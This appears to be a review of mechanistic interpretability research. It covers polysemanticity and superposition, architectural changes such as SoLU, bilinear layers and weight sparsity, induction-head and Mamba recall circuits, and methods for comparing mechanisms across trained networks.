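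A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the layer has no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says researchers often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, and quotes Neel Nanda's summary that superposition in neurons implies polysemanticity "but not the other way round".

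According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a list of the concepts that each neuron responds to does not show how many features a layer represents or how their directions are arranged. To show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, researchers have to recover that many features from it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines a further complication, which is that some words have several meanings. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may seem to mix two concepts when it is responding to one word.

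### Two features on one neuron by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, a phenomenon called incidental polysemanticity. At the start of training, one neuron happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do. If training amplifies this lead until only that neuron represents the feature, two features that start with the same leading neuron may both end up on it.

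The expected number of such collisions is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n features picks one of m neurons at random. Any two features pick the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

If 64 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,024 neurons, the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron is 64 × 63/2,048, or about 2. Even with 16 neurons for every feature, only about 13% of random assignments give each feature its own neuron.

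Not every collision produces a polysemantic neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of this work, explains why using a variant of the toy model that has no biases and at least as many dimensions as features. The variant adds an L1 penalty, which pushes all activations towards zero with equal strength, while the usual training signal pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Weights above a certain threshold therefore grow and the rest shrink, until each feature has a single neuron.

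If two features reach the same neuron with opposite signs, they can share it, because the output ReLU removes the negative response. If they have the same sign, each one triggers the other's output, and training shrinks one or both of their weights. The signs are opposite half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m), or one in the example above. The team tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest, and they report that the measured counts followed this trend with a constant close to 1/4.

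Because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, avoiding collisions takes far more neurons than features. With 256 features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls to one only at a width of about 16,000. The report suggests, only as an idea, a remedy that would need fewer neurons. It involves duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training a little longer, in the hope that each copy comes to represent one of the features.

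The model's training data never contain two features at once. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. This is plausible, since two features with opposite signs on one neuron, as with W = (1, −1), would cancel out when both were active. The team replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect.

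The L1 penalty is also uncommon in modern networks, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. They make a good case that random initialisation can create polysemantic neurons, but they don't show what share of the polysemantic neurons in language models arose this way.

### Changing the starting bias

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, also studied a case with plentiful neurons. They compressed 512 features, of which eight were active at a time on average, into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. They then presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if its strongest response made up more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all the features.

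Networks trained with different learning rates reached nearly the same loss but differed greatly in how many monosemantic neurons they had. (In the text, Jermyn and colleagues call the losses indistinguishable, but in a caption they describe them as slightly lower at higher rates.) With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. With low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, whereas the chance collisions above typically involve two. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what algorithm the most polysemantic networks used.

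The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias helps stop a neuron from activating on weak signals from features other than its own. Such signals are unavoidable here because 512 directions in 64 dimensions must overlap. To steer training, the researchers therefore shifted all starting biases by −1, which is large compared with the typical initial input to a neuron, about 0.125 or less. No neuron was active at first, so the error signal could not change any weights. A small weight decay on the biases slowly brought them back towards zero until neurons began to activate, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training.

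The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss comparable to that of the unmodified networks. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, which is close to the number of input dimensions. This number rose from 33 with 32 input dimensions to 130 with 128. Together, these neurons make a simple linear adjustment to the output.

In this experiment, initialisation affected how readable the neurons were but had little effect on performance. The experiment varied the average of the starting biases, which the usual rules set to zero or close to it, rather than the initialisation scale or the random draw. The result depended on the task. When the network had to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss, and a negative starting bias produced them reliably only with a high learning rate or slower weight decay.

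Widening the layer also increased the number of monosemantic neurons, even after there were more neurons than features and the loss had almost stopped falling. The shifted biases slightly increased the loss with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly reduced it with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by removing connections at random before training, but this raised the loss considerably.

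### Softmax linear units

Much of the same team behind the superposition model had already tried to obtain more readable neurons by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), replaced the usual function, GeLU, with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, giving much larger shares to larger values. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), whereas (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). SoLU nearly preserves a feature on a single neuron and shrinks one spread over many.

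Models using SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, LayerNorm, after SoLU recovered the lost performance. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, performance then stayed within the equivalent of a 5% change in model size.

Some of the researchers rated the interpretability of 60 neurons from each model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes per neuron looking at text excerpts on which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were marked as interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway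 between the standard model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may account for only part of the gain.

LayerNorm also has a hidden cost, because it enlarges the vectors that SoLU has made small. Softmax divides every value by the same total, and the rescaling cancels that division:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × eˣ)

A feature spread over many neurons can therefore still affect the output when no feature concentrated on a single neuron dominates. Such features look negligible in the activations before LayerNorm, which the researchers inspected. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, many more examples did not fit this description after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded.

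The researchers concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others. They also later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to others when weakly active. The experiment shows that the activation function affects which neurons look meaningful, but gives little reason to think the models as a whole became simpler.

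### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, took a different approach and removed the elementwise activation function altogether. Each neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. Every output of the layer is then a sum of products of two inputs, so for any chosen output one can collect all the coefficients in a symmetric matrix Q and write the output as xᵀQx. Standard linear algebra splits Q into perpendicular directions vᵢ, called eigenvectors, with strengths λᵢ, called eigenvalues:

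xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

The product x₁x₂, for example, equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The formula describes the layer exactly for every input, so researchers can look for structure in the weights without running the network on data. A ReLU layer has no such formula, because which neurons are active depends on the input.

Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of a digit's 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the leading eigenvectors detected its top stroke and its bottom curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. They also tested the method on a classifier whose labels followed a known rule, namely whether an image resembled a particular 1 or its negative. The weights contained one dominant eigenvector, which computed this similarity.

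These classifiers learned much the same features from different random seeds. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, and the similarity generally increased with network size. The training settings affected how easy the features were to interpret. Without regularisation, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels, while adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that weight decay and noisy training gave features that were easier to interpret.

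In language modelling, Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched the loss of a standard alternative given equal training time and did marginally worse given equal data. They also found a small circuit in a language model that reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after "not", but the weights alone were not enough to find it. They also needed input and output features from sparse autoencoders. The formula also covers only one layer. Stacking two bilinear layers produces products of four inputs, which are much harder to break down.

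The readable units in a bilinear layer are its eigenvectors, which can point in any direction, and the layer does not make its neurons monosemantic. No blinded raters compared the eigenvectors with features from ordinary layers, so the evidence that the eigenvectors are readable consists of pictures, the small number of large eigenvalues and the test with a known rule.

### Weight-sparse transformers

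Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead of the activation function. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with all weights available and gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero. Training could influence which connections remained, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had fixed the missing connections at random before training.

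Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss on the task low. The parts were individual neurons, attention channels, and the places where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The circuit's size was the number of connections between the remaining parts.

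Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Freezing everything outside the sparse circuits preserved performance on the tasks, while freezing only the circuits severely harmed it.

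Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and the complete model did make this error. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched brackets. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible label on a neuron.

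These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights reduced both circuit size and loss, because each neuron then had fewer connections. It was difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and in harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work.

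*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up this work by looking at single weights. It tests one of the coding models from Gao and colleagues, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. This extends the result beyond Python code, though still only to small models.

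### Simpler or only easier to read

An architecture can make a mechanism easier to read without making it simpler. For example, a bilinear layer's architecture lets researchers express its computation exactly in terms of eigenvectors. But finding only a few large eigenvalues doesn't show that an ordinary layer would have needed a more complicated computation for the same task.

The evidence for simpler mechanisms is stronger for weight-sparse transformers, because Gao and colleagues applied the same pruning method to sparse and dense models with equal loss. But the comparison favours the sparse models, because the method counts coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status in a dense transformer. A dense model could store the type of quotation mark along a single direction that involves hundreds of coordinates, and the method would count many parts where a rotation would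 reveal one. Weight sparsity gives the coordinates a special status, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights non-zero. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from better alignment with the axes rather than fewer steps.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) report that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models represent computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If this holds widely, polysemantic neurons are less of an obstacle to tracing circuits than the work on superposition suggested.

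Sparse training may have left the algorithm behind the bracket circuit the same and reduced the number of components that carry it out. Dense models of similar ability also failed on very long lists, which suggests that they too average over the text, though a shared weakness doesn't prove a shared algorithm. Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and because they trained the sparse model to match the dense one, the tests don't show that two models trained separately would share the mechanism.

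## How attention and recurrence lead to different copying circuits

The quotation-mark circuit in the weight-sparse transformer finds an earlier token and copies information from it. Language models have to copy more generally, because names, phrases and pieces of code recur throughout a text. An attention head can read any earlier token directly, but a recurrent network has to store whatever it may need later in a fixed-size state. Copying is therefore a good place to look for an effect of architecture on the mechanisms networks learn.

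### The induction circuit

If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, "Lovelace" is a good guess for the next word. More generally, after the sequence A B … A, a model should often predict B.

Transformers commonly do this with two attention heads in different layers. To decide where to attend, a head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can read. The better a key matches the query, the larger that token's share of attention. The head then copies another vector from the token, called its value. In the example, the circuit works as follows:

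1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token before and writes a record of "Ada" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer forms a query for tokens that came after "Ada". The record at "Lovelace" gives that position a matching key.
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position and raises its logit.

None of these steps depends on the particular words, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for induction heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

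### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at "Lovelace" can depend only on that token and its position, so it contains no information about "Ada". The second "Ada" can attend to the first, because the tokens are the same, but copying from there produces "Ada" again. Adding heads to the layer doesn't help, because no head can use another's output. The model can still memorise that "Lovelace" is likely when the current token is "Ada" and "Lovelace" appeared earlier, but it has to learn such a rule separately for every pair of words.

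*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves this limitation. The input is a sequence of k bits with a slot before each. One slot holds a question mark and the others hold 0. The sequence ends with another question mark, and the correct output is the bit after the marked slot. In a single layer, the final token receives a weighted average of values, and a bit's contribution to that average doesn't depend on the slot before it. The bits therefore reach the output as one summary, which is the same wherever the marked slot is. Since any bit could be the answer, the summary must encode all of them. With h heads, vectors of m numbers and p binary digits per number, it can hold roughly hmp bits, so hmp must grow in proportion to the length of the input. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed h and m, and with a p that grows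 only as the logarithm of the length.

The theorem barely constrains one-layer models on inputs of ordinary length. A one-layer model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number has an hmp of 147,456, while Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning on sequences of 512 tokens. Such a model might be large enough to solve the task by brute force, without the two-step circuit. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this type don't prove that a given number of heads must fail at every width and precision. The failure of trained one-layer models therefore depends partly on which solutions training finds. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and co-workers struggled to train one-layer transformers on an induction task but succeeded with two layers.

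### Giving the keys access to the previous token

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads and developed little of the advantage.

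This comparison does not establish the cause, because one-layer and two-layer models differ in more than their ability to form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest one alternative, that the models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce both induction heads and other ways of using context.

They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps. In each head, they replaced the key kⱼ at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

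k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own share s, between 0 and 1. With s = 0.1, the key at "Lovelace" is 90% "Ada" and 10% "Lovelace", so a query for "Ada" matches it without a previous-token head. The values are not mixed, so the head still copies "Lovelace".

If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, this change should produce the jump in one-layer models and might make it happen earlier in deeper ones. Both effects occurred. The modified one-layer model still had only one layer, so a general ability to combine layers cannot explain its improvement. Comparing finished models could not have ruled out that explanation, and it would not have shown the difference in timing if both models ended up with the same circuit.

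The modification may help with more than induction, because a mixed key gives a head information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change made less difference. Their strongest evidence comes from removing heads after training. In small models with attention but no MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

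### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened in the training process. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a small copying task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label. Accuracy stalled near 50% while the network guessed between the two labels it had seen, then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

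Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single induction head hardly affected it. Yet the model could still reach 98% accuracy with Head 3 as the only active head in the second layer. Removing heads one at a time would therefore make almost every head look unimportant, because the others can compensate. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads in overlapping combinations, so the connections between layers were redundant too.

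The network did not need this redundancy to learn the task. Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same initial weights once for each second-layer head, with only that head active. Every head learned the task alone, but later than the full network did, and some took longer than others. The heads have the same architecture, so these differences most likely come from their random starting weights. Head 3 was the fastest alone and became the strongest in the full network, but Head 1, the second strongest in the full network, was among the slowest alone. A head's own starting weights therefore don't fully determine its rank in the full network, and the heads probably affect each other's growth once one has formed.

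To find out why the circuit appears so suddenly, the researchers used clamping. Throughout training, they set chosen activations to the values those activations would have if one part of the circuit already worked, and let the network learn the rest.

| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Long stall, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
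| Complete output of the previous-token head | Stall, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label | Short stall, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token output and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Everything needed to find the matching character | Smoothly from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

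They explain the stall with a toy model in which three quantities are multiplied together. The simplest version adds a third weight to the two-weight model used earlier to explain lazy training, and training must bring the product abc to 1. Each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, abc takes about 99 time units to reach one half. With one weight held at 1, it takes 4.6 units, and with two held at 1, it takes 0.7 and there is no stall. When all three weights are trained, halving their starting values roughly doubles the time, which suggests that initialisation scale may also affect when an induction head forms.

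The data affects the timing as well. More characters slowed the matching part but not the copying part, and more labels did the reverse. Either change delayed the whole circuit, so its timing alone doesn't show which part was slow. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified task and a modified transformer, and finds that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. A difference in timing between two architectures is therefore informative only if the data and context length are the same.

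### Recall with a recurrent state

State-space models replace attention with a recurrent state. At each token i, a layer keeps part of its old state and adds something new:

hᵢ = F(cᵢ) ⊙ hᵢ₋₁ + G(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the processed input at that token, F determines how much of each entry in the state to keep, and G determines what to add. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so processing long texts takes less computation than with attention, but the model cannot go back to a token it failed to store.

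Mamba, one of the best-known designs, also has a short convolution in every layer. Before updating the state, the layer takes a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it, with weights that don't depend on the text. The mixed keys of Olsson and colleagues are in effect a convolution over two tokens. A single Mamba layer can therefore combine neighbouring tokens and then look for the result over a long distance, which an ordinary attention layer can't do.

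*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven architectures on associative recall. In this task, the network reads pairs of keys and values, such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, followed by the query C, and should answer 3. These keys and values are tokens in the text, unlike the key and value vectors inside an attention head. Each sequence had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values.

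The researchers located the stored information with interchange interventions. They replaced the relevant key in the text, which ruined the answer, then restored the original activation at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring it at the value token (3) repairs the answer, the first layer had already recorded the key there, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the query token repairs the answer, the first layer had already retrieved the information needed for the answer. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that networks of width 256 assigned to the correct answer. Based alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that takes less computation, and DeltaNet and Hyena are other alternatives to the transformer.

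| Architecture | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention and Based stored the association at the value and retrieved it in the second layer. The other three architectures performed the whole task in the first layer. Architecture did not fully determine which layer retrieved the answer, since one narrower Mamba network, of width 32, did so in its second layer.

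Although Hyena scored low, other networks without attention can perform associative recall. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that state-space layers combined with ordinary feed-forward layers can do so with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

### What the short convolution does

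Arora and colleagues looked inside Mamba's layers and revised the view, suggested by the results in the table, that there are two different algorithms. Mamba still learned the task when they shortened its convolution from four tokens to two, but failed when they shortened it to one or removed it. The network evidently needs the convolution to bring neighbouring tokens together.

They then repeated the interventions at the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution carried information about a key to the next key in the text. In the example, the association between C and 3 would be stored at F, the token after 3, and the state would then carry it to the query. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba also performs induction, since it first associates the key with the value and later retrieves the pair.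 Mamba's algorithm therefore resembles a transformer's, but it uses different components and positions.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, had found the same displacement in a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. They gave it sequences of the form A B … A and replaced activations along chosen paths with those from a sequence containing a different B. The state in layer 17 mattered most for the prediction, and the crucial information entered it one token after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. They call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it forms. It is probably not necessary for recall, because a two-token window was enough in Arora and colleagues' experiments, and that is too short to contain the key, its value and the next key.

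Mamba can also learn the transformer's arrangement on another task. Arora and colleagues generated sequences from a random grammar in which related tokens can be several positions apart, like "John" and "chicken" in "John decided to have chicken". Mamba learned this task even without its short convolution, storing the association at the value and retrieving it in the second layer, as the attention model did. At width 256, it scored 93.4% without the convolution, slightly above Based but below its own score with the convolution.

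This is good evidence that architecture affects which circuit a network learns, because the researchers removed one component and kept the task and the rest of the design the same. The effect also depended on the task, since the same change prevented Mamba from learning simple recall. However, they analysed the network with the best learning rate at each width, so the results are better evidence about successful runs than about typical ones.

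### Shared features in different architectures

Wang and colleagues also asked whether Mamba represents the same features as a transformer. They compared it with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size that uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and was trained on the same text, the Pile. Single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models, so they trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both. These networks rewrite activations as a sum of a few candidate features. For each Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens.

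The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia's features with those of another Pythia trained from a different seed, which gave 0.76. Comparing two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. Even two identical models would therefore not be expected to reach 1 with this method, and changing the architecture lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

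The small difference between 0.74 and 0.76 may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but about 295,000 in the other Pythia. The best match from a larger set tends to have a higher correlation. The matches were also closest for simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, and weaker for complex ones. Two models that process the same text in the same tokens would be expected to share such simple features.

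The feature comparison and the circuit result together show that two models can share many features and still move information between tokens in different ways. A transformer and a Mamba model may both have a feature for "Lovelace", but the transformer uses an attention head to record the preceding "Ada" at that token, while Mamba uses a convolution to combine both words one token later. The circuit comparison is less rigorous than the feature comparison because Wang and colleagues described the similarities and differences between the circuits without measuring them.

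### Larger models and hybrids

The retrieval circuits of transformers and state-space models look more alike in larger language models. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the model answers with a letter, and found the same two steps in both architectures. A "gather head" condenses each answer option into that option's last token. An "aggregate head" in a later layer then combines these summaries so that the model can pick a letter. State-space models have no attention heads, but their layers divide into comparable units, a few of which performed these two steps.

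The mechanism can be concentrated in very few heads. In one test, the transformer Llama-3.1-8B still scored 66% on MMLU with only the attention heads of its first 16 layers and one head in each of the next two. Removing either of those last two heads reduced the score to about 25%, which is chance level for four options, but the model's average on benchmarks that depend more on knowledge stayed at 39%.

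Bick and colleagues report that state-space models implement these steps less well because their attention-like weights are smoother and cannot switch sharply from one token to another. Hybrid models, which combine many state-space layers with a few attention layers, avoid this problem. In the pretrained hybrids they examined, the attention layers performed the aggregate step. Replacing a single gather or aggregate head in a pretrained state-space model with a form of attention also improved its retrieval. So when a model has both kinds of component, each step seems to be learned by the one that suits it.

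These findings appear to contradict those of Arora and colleagues, whose state-space models retrieved the answer in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the set-up, since small networks trained on artificial tasks may learn mechanisms that large language models don't use. The conflict is also smaller than it appears because Mamba's one-layer retrieval contains two steps. However, Llamba-8B is weaker evidence than the other state-space models in the study because it learned by imitating Llama-3.1-8B and may have inherited the transformer's way of retrieving information. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a better test of whether the mechanism arises independently.

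### What a comparison of released models can show

A study of number comparison illustrates how hard it is to find what causes a difference between released models. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six transformers questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the others were Meta's Llama3-8b and Google's Gemma2-9b. Each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

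To find the heads involved, the researchers swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer. They then replaced one head's output with its output for the original question and measured how far the answer moved back, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete return to the original answer). The table lists the three heads with the largest effects in each model.

| Model | Strongest head | Next | Next |
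|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3b | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9b-instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The researchers also plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, questions with the answer "yes" separated from those with the answer "no" only after the layer with the strongest heads. In Llama, they separated by layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, before the strongest head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads create the signal in Qwen, while in Llama and Gemma the signal emerges earlier and many heads contribute to it.

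The evidence for this contrast is mixed. Gemma does lack a dominant head, but Llama's strongest head stands out from the rest more clearly than the strongest head does in three of the four Qwen models. The plots are also a limited test, because they show only the two directions with the most variation and can miss a signal in a direction that accounts for little of it. The researchers did not trace connections between heads in Llama and Gemma because they had found no clear set of heads to start from, so the circuits in those models remain largely unknown.

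Even if the contrast were clear, we could not tell what caused it, because the three families come from different companies and differ in training data and recipe as well as in architecture. The Llama and Gemma models are larger than the Qwen models and, unlike them, are labelled "instruct", which indicates extra training to follow instructions. The models may also receive the numbers in different forms. The second number begins at the ninth position in Qwen and at the seventh in Llama, which suggests that Llama reads a four-digit number as two tokens and Qwen as four. Comparing multi-digit chunks is a different task from comparing digits one by one, so this could affect which circuit Llama learned. It cannot explain the result for Gemma, where the second number begins at the same position as in Qwen.

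The similarity within the Qwen family has the same problem, because those models share a developer, a general design and probably much of their training data. The comparison between Pythia and Mamba partly avoids this problem because it keeps the training text and tokenizer the same. To show that architecture causes the difference between Qwen and Llama, researchers would have to train both designs on the same data with the same recipe, and repeat each training run with several seeds.

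## Deciding whether two trained networks share a mechanism

Even if researchers trained the Qwen and Llama designs on the same data, with several seeds each, they would still have to decide which of the resulting networks share a mechanism. Comparing the weights is the most direct method, but it can miss a shared mechanism because networks with very different weights can perform exactly the same computation.

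### Changes that leave the function the same

Take a network with two ReLU neurons that computes the absolute value of x:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons can compute |x| using input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the output weights unchanged. For x = 2, the activations are (2, 0) in the original network and (0, 2) in the swapped one, but both output 2. The cosine similarity between the two lists of input weights is −1, the lowest possible value, so comparing raw weights would make the networks look like opposites. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, so two separately trained networks would almost never share an order by chance, even if their neurons computed the same functions.

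ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. For example, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's outputs. This doesn't work for tanh neurons, but flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's input weights, bias and output weights does, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Which weight changes leave the outputs the same therefore depends on the architecture.

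*Polymorphism Is Rotation* lists further changes of this kind that transformers allow. One can reorder the attention heads in a layer. One can also rotate a head's queries and keys together, because attention depends only on their dot products. The whole residual stream can be rotated too, since it has no privileged basis, but the rotation must apply to every component that reads from or writes to the stream. If a normalisation step scales each coordinate separately, the neighbouring weights must first absorb those scaling factors.

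Before comparing weights, researchers have to search for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that bring the two networks closest together. The search may miss the best alignment, so a large remaining difference is weak evidence for different mechanisms unless the same search can realign a scrambled copy of one network with the original.

### How the main comparisons can mislead

Another way to compare two networks is to run both on the same inputs and compare their activations. The simplest method pairs each neuron or feature with its best match in the other network, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. This method can pair several neurons with the same one. If one network has three fur detectors, and the other has one fur detector and two wheel detectors, all three neurons in the first network can match the second network's fur detector perfectly. The wheel detectors' lack of a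 counterpart shows up only when the second network's neurons are matched to the first's.

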